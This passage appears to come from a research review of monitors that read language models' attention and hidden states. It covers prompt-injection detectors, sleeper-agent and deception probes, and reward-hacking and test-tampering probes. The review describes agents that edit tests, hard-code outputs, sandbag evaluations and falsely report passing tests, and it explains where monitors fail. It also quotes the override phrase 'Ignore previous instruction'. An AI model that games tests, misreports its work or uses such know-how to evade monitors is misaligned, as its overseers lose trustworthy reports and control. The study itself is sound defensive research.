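Other researchers have measured attention directly, often as the share that goes to the model's instructions. This share tends to fall as an episode gets longer because attention weights must sum to one. If attention were spread evenly, a 200-token instruction would receive 14% of it in a context of 1,400 tokens and 5% in a context of 4,000. The coding agent first fails the test at 1,400 tokens and turns to editing it at 4,000, but the share would fall just as much if the agent never switched.

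The decline can be less even in real models. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each had its own system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the context, such as "Always reply in French." On average over 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own prompt and began to follow the other copy's.

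To look for a cause, Li and colleagues tracked one attention head in the smaller LLaMA2-7B over 12 conversations. The head's attention to the system prompt stayed almost level within each turn and dropped sharply between turns. The drops occur when new messages enter the context, so an alarm on every drop would go off at every turn, whether or not the model's behaviour had changed. They describe the falling attention and the drift only as occurring together.

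*Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) tracks attention to the prompt by averaging it in the last layer at every token. This measure could in principle show when a switch happened, but a monitor would first have to distinguish a sudden drop from the ordinary decline in attention. Other parts of the context also lose attention. In *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking* (2026), attention to any single earlier turn fell as the dialogue grew.

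A signal may show when a change happened but still come too late to warn of it. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) describes a model that got stuck repeating itself while writing a book. The model's attention to material outside the current chapter began to rise and fall in time with the repeated text, but only once the loop had emerged.

*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) links agents' tendency to imitate what they did before to their attention to their own earlier replies, particularly at matching positions. A coding agent might keep repairing the function partly because its context is full of repairs, and its attention to those repairs might fall when it changes strategy. The study compares ways of reducing imitation but does not test whether attention changes before a switch.

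Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured the prompt's influence more directly. Xiang gave a model two different prompts followed by exactly the same text, so any remaining difference between the hidden states had to come from the prompts. In the deeper layers of trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the difference shrank roughly as

difference ∝ t^(−α), with α between about 0.55 and 0.7

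where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. With α = 0.6, the difference falls by about a third each time t doubles, and by 92% between token 16 and token 1,024. This is drift, so the curve cannot locate a switch.

Xiang also raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens to offset the growing context. The prompt's influence then faded much more slowly or stopped fading, although the strongest adjustment made the model much worse at predicting text. This is good evidence that the prompt's influence fades in these small models because its tokens receive less attention as the context grows.

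### Detecting injected instructions

Attention has worked better for detecting *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found in *Attention Tracker* that certain attention heads shift their focus from the user's instruction to the injected one. They call this the distraction effect.

To find these heads, they used 30 random sentences, with and without an added "Ignore previous instruction and say ...". They kept a head if its attention to the original instruction met this condition:

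(normal mean − 4 × normal SD) − (attack mean + 4 × attack SD) > 0

where SD is the standard deviation. For example, a head with means of 0.60 and 0.20 passes if both standard deviations are 0.04, because 0.44 − 0.36 = 0.08. It fails if they are 0.06. The detector then averages the selected heads' attention from the last token of the input to the instruction, and flags the input if the average is low.

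This method worked well on short, single-turn inputs but much less well on agents. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested it on about 50 examples from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which injections arrive inside the results of tool calls. For most of the model families they tried, it performed close to chance. They attribute this to long, structured tool outputs, which change how attention is distributed even without an attack. Their version uses every attention head and gives more weight to those that reliably separate attacks from normal inputs. It improved detection, but classifiers trained on other data still transferred poorly to AgentDojo.

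Results on newer models are more encouraging. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) tested several detectors on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, using 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs per model. The paper separated attacks that the model went on to follow from those that failed. PIShield, included for comparison, is a probe on the hidden state of the input's last token.

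| Detector and model | AUC, successful attacks | AUC, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker, Qwen | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| Attention Tracker, Gemma | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| PIShield, Qwen | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| PIShield, Gemma | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention was better at detecting attacks that changed the model's behaviour, while the probe was better at detecting attacks the model ignored. Both readings came before the model wrote anything, so attention contained some information about what the model was going to do. This is more useful for a runtime monitor than a sign that an attack is present. However, all the prompts clearly marked where the user's task ended and the outside content began, which may have made the shift in attention easier to detect than it would be in a real agent.

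All these detectors classify a whole input and do not locate a switch within the response. An operator could take a reading after each tool result. In the coding episode, one reading would come just after the second failure message, before the agent turned to the test, and the next only after the edit. The episode contains no injected instruction, so the operator would have to find different attention heads, perhaps ones whose attention shifts from the function to the expected value.

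A detector can have a high AUC for whole inputs or responses without giving early warning. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) shows this with probes for text that degenerates into loops. Keeping only one token's score, usually from deep inside the loop, removed almost every early warning but left the AUC unchanged.

### Heads that single out pivotal sentences

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for turning points inside a response. They studied 20 mathematics solutions, averaging 144 sentences each, from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. For every attention head, they measured how much attention each sentence received from later sentences, excluding those closest to it. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrated attention on a few sentences. These sentences mostly stated plans, expressed uncertainty or checked earlier work, while ordinary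 calculations received little attention.

In one solution, the model clearly changed strategy while working out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four, which gives the wrong answer, 20. In sentence 13, it suggested converting the number to decimal, which eventually led to the correct answer, 19. When the researchers resumed the model 100 times from each sentence, its expected accuracy fell over sentences 6 to 12 and rose sharply at sentence 13. Forcing the model to answer immediately did not reveal this turning point, because the model had chosen a better method but not yet carried it out. A monitor that relies on forced answers could similarly miss a coding agent's new plan.

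Receiver heads are a much weaker guide to a sentence's effect on later sentences than resuming the model is. The attention a sentence received from these heads had a correlation of only 0.22 with its measured effect. A sentence's position also affects its attention score, since a later sentence shares attention with more earlier ones.

Some evidence suggests that the receiver heads themselves matter for accuracy. Disabling 512 of the model's 1,920 heads, starting with the strongest receiver heads, cut accuracy from 64% to 28%, while disabling 512 other heads in the same layers cut it to 37%. With only 256 heads disabled, accuracy was 49% for the receiver heads and 53% for the others, so the difference was clear only when the larger number was disabled.

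This method can locate a pivotal sentence within a response only in hindsight, because the score depends on attention from later sentences. The solutions averaged about 29 tokens per sentence. If the coding agent wrote sentences of that length and the monitor had to wait for the fourth sentence after the pivot, the first score would arrive about 145 tokens after onset, just before the edit takes effect at 150. That score would also be based on a single later sentence.

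### Attention weights as explanations

Barez and colleagues caution that a large attention weight does not necessarily mean a large influence on the output, and this applies to all these measures. A head multiplies each token's weight by the token's value vector, which carries the information the head takes from that token, so the effect depends on both. If two tokens have weights of 0.7 and 0.2 and, for simplicity, single-number values of 0.1 and 1.5, they contribute 0.07 and 0.30. The second token contributes about four times as much as the first, with less than a third of the attention.

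Xiang found a similar mismatch in trained models. The first token and certain delimiters in the prompt received much of the attention but carried no information specific to that prompt. Measuring direct attention to the prompt also misses any information that reaches the current token through the tokens in between.

Behaviour can diverge from attention too. In *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted one of five messages while a model was failing. A scrambled message received the most attention but had no effect on behaviour, while the only message that changed behaviour ranked third. But the researchers averaged attention over all the heads in one layer, so a few influential heads could have followed a different pattern.

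Attention may still affect what the model does. Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the model's predictions for later sentences changed. The results correlated modestly with those from resuming the model, at 0.20 on average and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. An investigator could use the same method to test whether attention to the second failure message causes the coding agent to edit the test, by blocking attention to that message, resuming the run from token 4,000 and seeing whether the agent still makes the edit. Blocking attention puts the model in an unusual state, though, so a change in behaviour could partly be a side effect.

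As with probes, attention can be useful for monitoring even while the dispute is unsettled, but the signal may fail when conditions change. Attention Tracker worked on short inputs without a causal account, but the lack of one made it hard to predict that it would fail on long tool outputs.

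## Probes that recognise an unsafe strategy while it is under way

By token 4,090 of the coding episode, the agent has been working towards the test edit for 90 tokens. At that point, a monitor only needs to recognise from the current hidden state that the agent is in an unsafe mode, without forecasting anything.

In an early test, probes detected unsafe behaviour with an AUC above 0.99. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes the test, which used models that Anthropic had deliberately trained to misbehave, for example by writing vulnerable code, whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. The researchers built the probes without examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. They used generic pairs of exchanges in which a user asks whether the model is doing something dangerous and the model answers yes or no. They attribute the result to how unusually prominently these models'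 hidden states represent whether a prompt will set off the bad behaviour. Training on a trigger may itself have created that prominence, so other kinds of misbehaviour could be harder to detect.

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) tested probes on more realistic cases, in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. The probes separated honest from deceptive responses with AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999. Researchers have since begun scoring each token as the model writes it, and have found that a probe's training labels largely determine what it detects.

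### Labels that record the model variant

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned several variants of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A control variant learned from ordinary instructions and answers, and a "hack" variant learned only from examples of reward hacking. Four others learned from mixtures containing 5% to 90% hacking examples. The monitor processes each token in four steps:

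1. A *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network, rewrites the hidden state as 8,000 features, only a few of which are active at once. These features are often easier to interpret than the original numbers.
2. The monitor rescales the features and compresses them into a shorter vector.
3. A linear classifier converts this vector into the probability that the hack variant produced the token.
4. The monitor averages the probabilities over the last four layers and all tokens of the reasoning. It flags the response if the average reaches 0.5.

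The classifiers learned only from the control and hack variants, but the average score generally rose with the share of hacking examples in the mixtures too. Wilhelm and colleagues also used the F1 score to compare the monitor's verdicts with GPT-4o's judgements of the answers. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 for variants trained on any hacking examples.

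The timing of the signal depended on the model. In Llama, the score was high early in the reasoning and then fell, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. In Falcon, it rose late for variants with few hacking examples and was more even for the others. Each model's pattern was similar across reasoning lengths from 64 to 512 tokens. A monitor that read only the last part of the reasoning would therefore suit Qwen but miss the strongest signal in Llama. These patterns are averages over many prompts, so they do not show whether the score jumps within a single response.

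A more basic problem is that the training labels record which variant produced the text. Every token from the hack variant counts as a positive example, even if it belongs to an honest answer. The two variants have different weights and were trained on different kinds of text, so their hidden states may differ in ways unrelated to cheating. A probe could therefore match the labels perfectly by recognising the variant instead of the cheating.

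The F1 scores do not rule out the possibility that the probe recognises only the variant, not the hacking. If 90% of a variant's answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would have a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.95. A better test would compare hacking and honest answers from the same variant. A probe that recognised only the variant could not detect a switch within an episode, because the weights stay the same throughout.

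### The same score inside an agent

*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, applied this monitor to agents that alternate between reasoning and acting. The main environment was a version of ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, modified to let the agent cheat in ways such as choosing an easy grader or claiming to have finished when it had not. The table gives the results for the Qwen variants.

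| Hacking examples in training | Average hacking score | Steps that exploit a loophole |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 0.495 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 0.816 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.283 | 4.9% |
| 50% | 0.894 | 45.0% |
| 100% (hack) | 0.966 | 1.9% |

The variant with the highest score hardly ever cheated, and the 10% variant cheated more than the control despite scoring much lower. Wilhelm and Kao conclude that the score measures a latent tendency that leads to cheating only in some situations. The results also fit the simpler explanation that the classifier had partly learned to recognise its two training variants.

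The exploit rates need some caution because they don't match the paper's other figures. A rate of 45% over the 50% variant's 609 steps would mean 274 exploits, but the paper's prediction test includes only 184 across all five variants. The difference between the 50% and 100% variants is too large for this discrepancy to explain.

Wilhelm and Kao then tested whether context makes the hacking score more useful. They used the score, the entropy of the model's token probabilities, and facts about the situation, such as the step number and the previous action, to predict at each step whether the next action would be bad. For bad actions in general, the AUC rose from 0.565 with the score alone to 0.667 with all the inputs. For explicit exploits, it fell slightly, from 0.769 to 0.756. Context therefore helped mainly with the broader category, which includes invalid and counterproductive moves unrelated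 to reward hacking. Entropy did improve the prediction of exploits on the paper's preferred measure, which gives more weight to precision.

Even the 0.769 is hard to interpret, because the test pooled all five variants and about three-quarters of the exploits came from the 50% variant. A detector that simply flagged every step by that variant would catch those exploits and wrongly flag at most 7% of honest steps. Its AUC would be about 0.84, although it could not distinguish exploits from honest steps by the same agent. Within the 50% variant, the hacking score reached an AUC of 0.834, but this was the best of several settings and covered only 39 exploits.

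Context is still worth including because an agent inclined to cheat can do so only where a loophole exists. The same score should therefore cause more concern when the coding agent can write to the test file than when it can only read it. In WebShop, a simulated online shop where the risk is a bad purchase, Wilhelm and Kao found that the score and entropy together predicted Qwen's bad purchases with an AUC of only 0.596. They did not test the effect of context there. In ALFWorld, they found no general rise in the hacking score before risky actions.

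### Labels that record the act

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used labels based on what the agent did. They collected 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B wrote programs for competition problems. The agent had up to three turns per problem and saw the test results after each turn. It could edit the test file in one version of the task, but in the other the tests were read-only, so it could cheat only in the program itself, for example by printing the expected outputs.

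A judge model, GPT-5.4, labelled most runs from their final files, and simple rules labelled the rest. Each run received an attempt label, which is positive if the files contain a shortcut, and a success label, which also requires the program to pass the visible tests and fail a hidden set. A human reviewer agreed with the attempt label in 97% of 305 sampled runs.

If the coding agent changes one expected value but a second test still fails, the attempt label is positive because the agent followed the same strategy as in the original example, but the success label is negative. When tests were editable, only 294 of the 11,003 attempts in the training data succeeded. A probe trained on success therefore learned from data in which almost all test tampering was labelled acceptable.

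On editable tests, probes trained on successful shortcuts had AUCs of 0.13 to 0.65 for detecting attempts, compared with 0.96 to 0.998 for probes trained on attempts. Most of the success-trained probes were below 0.5, so they tended to rank attempts below honest work. Probes trained on an equally small number of attempts still reached 0.94 and 0.99, so the shortage of positive examples was not the main cause of the low AUCs. On read-only tests, where most shortcuts in the training data succeeded, the choice of label mattered much less.

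Cheating is more common on some problems than others, so a probe could do well across the whole dataset by recognising those problems. Jiang and colleagues also controlled for this by computing a separate AUC for each problem, comparing its cheating runs with its honest ones, and averaging the results over 239 problems held out of training.

### Averaging the eight highest token scores

A shortcut may occupy only a small part of a program. An average over all tokens can hide it, while the single highest score is sensitive to noise. The main HackTrace probe takes a middle course. It joins the hidden states from layers 18 and 24 of the model's 36 and computes a score u for each token:

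u = w·LN([h₁₈; h₂₄]) + b

LN (layer normalisation) puts the numbers on a common scale. The monitor's score after t tokens is the average of the eight highest values of u so far. For example, if 8 tokens in a 400-token turn score 4 and the other 392 score −1, the average over all tokens is −0.9, but the average of the top eight is 4.

This score can rise during a turn but never fall, because a later token either enters the top eight or has no effect. It suits an alarm that should stay on once the agent has written a shortcut. But if the agent considered editing the test and then rejected the idea, a high score from that passage would remain until the end of the turn.

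The probe reached an AUC of 0.987 on completed turns. It added about 3 ms of computation per turn, compared with about 25 ms to generate a single token. Jiang and colleagues also tested a method close to Anthropic's yes/no questions. It asks the model whether it responded truthfully, supplies the answer "Yes" and reads the hidden state at that point. This method reached an AUC of 0.993 but took about 31 ms and required another pass through the model.

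Hidden states were hardly needed once the files were complete. A classifier using 22 simple features of the final code and tests scored 0.985. On editable tests it scored 0.991, compared with 0.981 for the probe. Combining both kinds of evidence gave 0.997. In the read-only test data, 93% of the cheating solutions had a comment naming the shortcut, so the probe may partly have been recognising those comments. But another version of the probe still scored 0.980 on a later set of programs without words such as "hardcode" or "expected", so it did not depend on those words alone.

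### Scores before the turn is complete

The main advantage of hidden states is that a monitor can read them before the files are complete. Jiang and colleagues applied the same probe, without retraining it, to the first part of each run's final turn.

| Share of final turn | All tests | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.794 | 0.887 | 0.623 |
| 25% | 0.833 | 0.896 | 0.716 |
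| 50% | 0.917 | 0.940 | 0.873 |
| 75% | 0.949 | 0.950 | 0.946 |
| 100% | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |

The high figures for editable tests after only 10% of the turn may reflect earlier turns rather than the new text, since hidden states depend on both and the agent may already have changed the tests. With read-only tests, the probe was not much better than guessing after 10% of the turn and needed about half the turn to become reasonably accurate.

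Jiang and colleagues say that these results do not show that a shortcut can be detected before the agent acts. They chose the reading points using each turn's final length, which a live monitor would not know, and they did not record the token at which each shortcut began. By 75% of the way through the turn, the agent may already have written the altered test. An alarm at that point could still be useful, because the software runs the files only after the turn ends. In a turn of 600 tokens, the longest allowed, 150 tokens would remain.

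### New prompts and new kinds of shortcut

The agent cheated often when its instructions made passing the visible tests its only goal, "by any means necessary". With a neutral prompt and read-only tests, it took a shortcut in only 0.9% of 4,000 runs. When the tests were editable, removing "by any means necessary" made little difference, and the agent still took shortcuts in 19.5% of runs. That prompt still allowed changes to both files, so permission to edit the tests may have mattered more than the encouragement to cheat.

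The probe still ranked runs well under these new prompts, with an AUC of 0.978 in both versions, but its false-alarm rate was less stable. The threshold that flagged 1% of honest runs in the main test flagged 0.1% of them with the neutral read-only prompt and 3.0% with the changed editable prompt.

New kinds of shortcut were a greater problem, especially the one in the running example. When Jiang and colleagues removed all examples of test tampering from the training positives, the AUC for detecting it fell from 0.97 to 0.76. When they instead removed all examples of hard-coded outputs, the AUC for detecting those barely changed, at 0.992.

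The best way to combine token scores also varied. In another coding environment, averaging the eight highest scores gave an AUC of 0.634, while learning how much weight to give each token gave 0.917. The order reversed when the researchers trained both versions only on editable tests and applied them to read-only ones. Averaging then reached 0.959 and the learned weighting 0.671. A developer therefore has to test the probe on the new environment and on the shortcuts it is meant to catch.

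Another test of a probe is whether it still works as the model changes. Jiang and colleagues used the HackTrace score as a penalty during reinforcement learning, which gave the model an incentive to evade it. Over 120 training steps, cheating made up 1.5% of passing solutions on average, compared with 85% without the penalty. The probe's AUC on the model's new outputs was still 0.95 late in that period. When they used a detector based on word frequencies instead, its AUC eventually fell from 0.96 to 0.14 as the model learned to cheat with few comments. The model did not learn to evade the classifier based on 22 features of the files, so hidden states were not the only robust signal.

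### Desperation during repeated failure

Another approach is to look for an internal condition that accompanies cheating, rather than learn from examples of cheating as HackTrace did. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes an episode much like the running example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to write a function to sum a list of numbers under an impossibly short time limit. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It eventually noticed that all the test inputs shared a mathematical property and wrote a fast shortcut that worked only for lists with that property.

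The researchers tracked the activation of a "desperate" vector through the episode. It was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure and spiked when the model considered cheating. It fell again once the shortcut passed the tests.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) explain how they built such vectors in the full paper, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the hidden states over its stories and subtracted the average across emotions. They then removed directions that also varied strongly in emotionally neutral text. As with the assistant axis, the activation is a hidden state's position along the resulting vector. None of the labels concerned cheating or a fine-tuned variant, so the vector cannot have been fitted directly to either. The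 researchers stress that the vector does not show that the model feels anything.

On a set of similar tasks, adding the vector to the model's hidden states made it cheat more, while adding a "calm" vector made it cheat less. During some of the extra cheating, the model's reasoning was methodical and showed no sign of emotion, so a monitor that looked for desperation in the text would have missed it.

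Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vector represents the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming text, which may not be the assistant's own. This is an important weakness in a monitoring signal. In another experiment, the vector was active while the model read other people's desperate emails. The vector also does not encode a lasting state of the assistant, so by itself it does not meet the definition of a mode.

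Whether such vectors represent emotions is also disputed. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the method would recover any direction that correlates with emotional stories, including one for the situation a character is in. A monitor based on the vector might therefore detect only the repeated failures. Ruling this out requires a comparison with runs in which the agent failed honestly.

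### Cheating and honest runs on impossible tasks

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Breaking Bad* with a related vector they call "task badness". They built it from 1,774 stories about 50 tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering lost data, by subtracting the average hidden state for tasks going well from the average for tasks going badly. The stories contained no reward hacking. In a check on Qwen3.6-27B and two other models, the task-badness score rose with the number of failed attempts mentioned in a sentence, up to about ten, but not with the number of seconds the test took.

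They then compared 48 runs in which Qwen cheated on impossible tasks from ImpossibleBench with 48 in which it did not. They measured task badness as a percentage of the hidden state's length. In the cheating runs, it rose on average from about 3.8% to 6.1% over the ten turns before the first test edit. In the runs without cheating, which they aligned at the typical turn for an edit, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points. The two averages separated about five turns before the edit.

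The level of the score did not reliably identify cheating, since 73% of the runs without cheating reached the level typical of an edit at some point. The rise in the score within a run better separated runs with cheating from runs without it, with an AUC of 0.77. A monitor would therefore have to compare each agent's score with that agent's earlier scores.

Task badness peaked at 6.5% in the turn after the edit, when the model was reasoning about editing files it had been told to leave alone. By the last three turns it had dropped to 0.8%, close to the level on solvable tasks, while the runs that kept failing honestly were still at 5.6%. A monitor that treated a high score as a sign of cheating would by then have flagged the honest runs and cleared the ones that cheated. Task badness reflects the pressure before the switch, so recognising the new mode would need another probe, perhaps one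 trained on the cheating.

The pattern was weaker in Gemma-4-31B. In GPT-OSS-20B, the score was high in failing runs generally and did not distinguish runs where the model cheated from those where it failed without cheating.

To see whether emotion or the state of the task mattered more, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split the vector into a part that 53 emotion vectors could account for and a remainder. Both parts rose before the edit, with AUCs of 0.80 and 0.75. On a task where Qwen normally cheated in 97% of runs, subtracting the emotional part reduced cheating to 33%, and subtracting the remainder reduced it to 70%. This suggests the emotional part has more influence. But the emotion vectors also came from stories, so they may themselves represent situations, as the critique argues.

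Subtracting the whole vector reduced cheating on the same task to 39%, and doubling the strength eliminated it. However, in 13 of 20 episodes at the higher strength, the agent repeatedly reported that the failing test had passed.

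## Can a probe predict a harmful action before it is taken?

A probe that recognises the unsafe mode at token 4,090 leaves 60 tokens before the edit to the test file takes effect. A probe that predicted the edit at token 3,900, right after the second failure, would leave 250. The claim that a probe can do this rests on four premises:

1. The hidden states contain a signal before the action.
2. The signal concerns that particular action, not just a situation in which such actions are common.
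3. The signal holds on new tasks and under new conditions.
4. It comes early enough to use.

A probe can achieve a high AUC by detecting the conditions in which a harmful action is more likely, without detecting whether the agent will take it. Suppose a coding agent edits a test in 30 of 100 episodes with two failed repairs, and in none of 900 other episodes. A probe that detected only the two failures would give those 100 episodes the same high score. Its AUC over all 1,000 episodes would be 0.96, although it could not distinguish the 30 episodes with an edit from the 70 without one.

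### Failure predicted three steps ahead

In *Goal-Drift Probes*, linear probes predicted an agent's failure three steps in advance with an AUC of 0.989. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct working on ALFWorld household tasks, and the probes used hidden states from the middle of the network.

An agent that never completes its task keeps going until it runs out of steps, so a high step number can itself be a sign of failure. To control for this, the researchers removed everything in the hidden states that a linear function of the step number could explain. For example, if one activation averages 2 + 0.1 × step, a value of 3.4 at step 10 becomes 3.4 − 3 = 0.4. The AUC was still at least 0.939 at every layer, so the step number is unlikely to explain most of the signal.

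The probes did less well on new runs, with an AUC of 0.88–0.91 on two collections with different random seeds and 0.88–0.90 on a separate ALFWorld split. These figures are a better guide than 0.989 to how the probes would perform in use. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.815 with the same model and environment, using early rounds and testing each probe on unseen tasks. In a crafting game, their probe on this model reached 0.86 after one round. At that point, scores based only on observable behaviour were barely better than guessing.

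These results support the first premise, but the signal may reflect the task more than the current run. The goal-drift researchers could also decode the agent's task from the hidden states, with 83.4% balanced accuracy, and some tasks are harder than others. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* gives an example in which an agent attempted two coding tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that assigns each run the failure rate of its task has an AUC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but 0.50 within either task.

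The study therefore compared successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model. Here, probes using hidden states from the first ten turns had an average AUC of 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for another. The data for the second model ruled out an AUC of about 0.554 or higher. For some weaker agents, predictions from behaviour improved later in the run, from an AUC of 0.517 after two turns to 0.653 after twenty.

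The goal-drift probes also reached a mean AUC of 0.99 on task types absent from their training data, so they did not rely only on recognising familiar tasks. They may still have detected general difficulty rather than goal drift, which could be tested by comparing repeated runs of the same task.

### Reading an overwrite before the command exists

*Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash*, a study by Sarfati from the interpretability company Goodfire, predicts a single action rather than the outcome of a run. Sarfati gave a coding agent real software issues and used the agent's hidden states to predict whether its next command would overwrite a file.

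A command counted as an overwrite if it changed or removed at least one file that had existed at the start of the episode. Software checked for this after every command by comparing the files with a copy from the start. Creating a new file did not count, nor did editing a file the agent had created.

The definition does not depend on whether the change is harmful. The agent had permission for all 546 overwrites in the main collection, and it never changed an existing file in the 100 episodes where this was forbidden. In the running example, repairing the function and editing the test would both be overwrites, so this probe could not distinguish them.

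Sarfati's first probe had an AUC of 0.981, mostly from recognising which tool the agent was about to use. Predicting from the tool alone gave 0.959, because nearly all overwrites went through a dedicated editing tool. Sarfati then removed that tool and paired each overwrite with a harmless command of the same kind, from a similar step and with similar prompt length. The probe now had to distinguish, for example, a Python script that changes an existing file from one that does not.

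The new probe read the hidden state at the marker that opens a tool call, before the model had written any of the command. On 350 commands from four unfamiliar code repositories, it reached an AUC of 0.986.

In 194 of these cases the model wrote no reasoning before the command, so a monitor that reads reasoning would have had nothing to read. The probe still scored 0.978 on them. The table compares the methods on the other 156 cases.

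| Monitor | AUC | Overwrites caught at a 1.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.994 | 96.9% |
| Word-frequency classifier on the reasoning | 0.893 | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 judging the reasoning | 0.893 | 9.4% |

The comparison gives the probe an advantage because hidden states depend on the whole transcript, whereas the judge received only the latest reasoning and a short description of the setting. In one case, an editing script had failed because it ran in the wrong directory, and the model then wrote little more than that it would rerun the script. The probe flagged an overwrite, while the judge put the chance of one at 20%. A judge that had also received the previous command could easily have predicted the overwrite.

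The probe's errors suggest that it detects an intention to edit. Most of its five false alarms were attempted edits that failed, and most of its 11 misses were indirect overwrites, such as running a script the agent had written several turns earlier. This is good evidence for the second premise, at least for an ordinary action. But the two commands in each pair came from different episodes, so their contexts could still differ. For example, one agent might have just found the bug while the other was still looking for it.

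The signal was strongest just before the command and weakened quickly at earlier tokens. Sarfati applied a similar probe to earlier tokens in cases with reasoning, and its AUC fell from 0.962 one token earlier to 0.919 at four tokens and 0.771 at sixteen. The software runs a command only when it is complete, so the usable lead time is roughly the length of the command. If the coding agent opened its tool call at token 4,120, a monitor would have about 30 tokens before the command ran.

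Sion (2026) points out in *Before the Choice* that a reading taken before the output may still come after the model has committed to that output. For example, the grid agent that Okcu and colleagues studied usually settled on a move hundreds of tokens before writing its conclusion. The overwrite probe may also detect a decision that the model has already made. Detecting it then is enough for an alarm, but does not show that anyone could have predicted the decision.

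### Separating the action from the situation

In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested three kinds of internal signal and found that none was a robust monitor of future actions.

The first was a direction in hidden states that separated a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from its base version with an AUC of 1.000. The researchers then supplied the beginning of an unsafe response and examined 342 cases in which the model continued it unsafely. The score did not cross its threshold in any of them. Like the labels used by Wilhelm and colleagues, the direction distinguished two versions of a model and did not have to contain information about the next action. A lower threshold might have caught some cases, but the perfect separation of the two versions did not show where to set it.

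For the second, they trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of similar unsafe beginnings. These probes identified the subject area of the prompt with an AUC of 0.999, but the best probe for future behaviour reached only 0.801. That probe was 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always predicting the more common outcome.

The third method used emotion vectors in Gemma-3-27B, in a scenario where the model could use a tool for blackmail. The vectors were meaningful, but comparisons with unrelated directions, such as those for cats and weather, weakened the evidence that the emotion vectors' steering effects were specific to emotion.

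Fomin and colleagues also used a *minimal pair*, two inputs that are identical up to some point and then differ in one important respect. The model's hidden states were indistinguishable before the first difference, as they should be in a transformer, because each hidden state depends only on the text up to its own token.

An early warning can't reflect information the agent has not yet received. Suppose two coding episodes are identical until the second test result, which is a failure in one and a pass in the other, and the agent edits the test only after the failure. A probe's score before that result is the same in both episodes, so it can't show which one will contain the edit, though a high score might reflect a real risk, such as a difficult bug. Sion proves a general version of this limit. If a decoder receives identical information about both members of a pair, and the correct answers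 differ, it can be right about at most one of them, so its accuracy on such pairs cannot exceed 50%.

Even a score that separates the two episodes after the result might reflect only the failure message, so the investigator still needs to compare it with scores from honest runs that failed just as often.

Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, argues that the choice of training examples may explain some of these negative results. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and prompt injections from AgentDojo, which the model sometimes obeyed. Sinha first trained a probe to separate cases with an unsafe tool call from all other cases, including those with no attack. The probe separated attacked cases from clean ones with an AUC of 1.000, even when the model had ignored the attack. Among attacked cases, its AUC for predicting an unsafe call was only 0.672.

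Sinha then trained probes only on attacked cases. The best one predicted the unsafe call up to two steps early with an AUC of 0.853, or 0.795 when no user task appeared in both the training and test data. A simple classifier of the visible text did about as well, with 0.855 and 0.780. Better training examples therefore recovered a predictive signal, but reading hidden states gave little or no advantage over reading the text in this setting. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, however, a linear probe on hidden states from the reasoning predicted unsafe final responses significantly better than human readers, language models and text classifiers did.

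Sinha's model always chose the most likely next token, so each prompt always produced the same outcome. The probe could learn which prompts lead to unsafe calls, but the experiment could not test whether it would distinguish safe from unsafe runs of the same prompt.

### A robot probe under a new disturbance

Results on the third premise are mixed. Sarfati's first overwrite probe still reached an AUC of 0.940 on the second collection, where the agent had different tools. But when Fomin and colleagues trained their Llama probes on one subject area and applied them to another, they found no benefit in five of six combinations.

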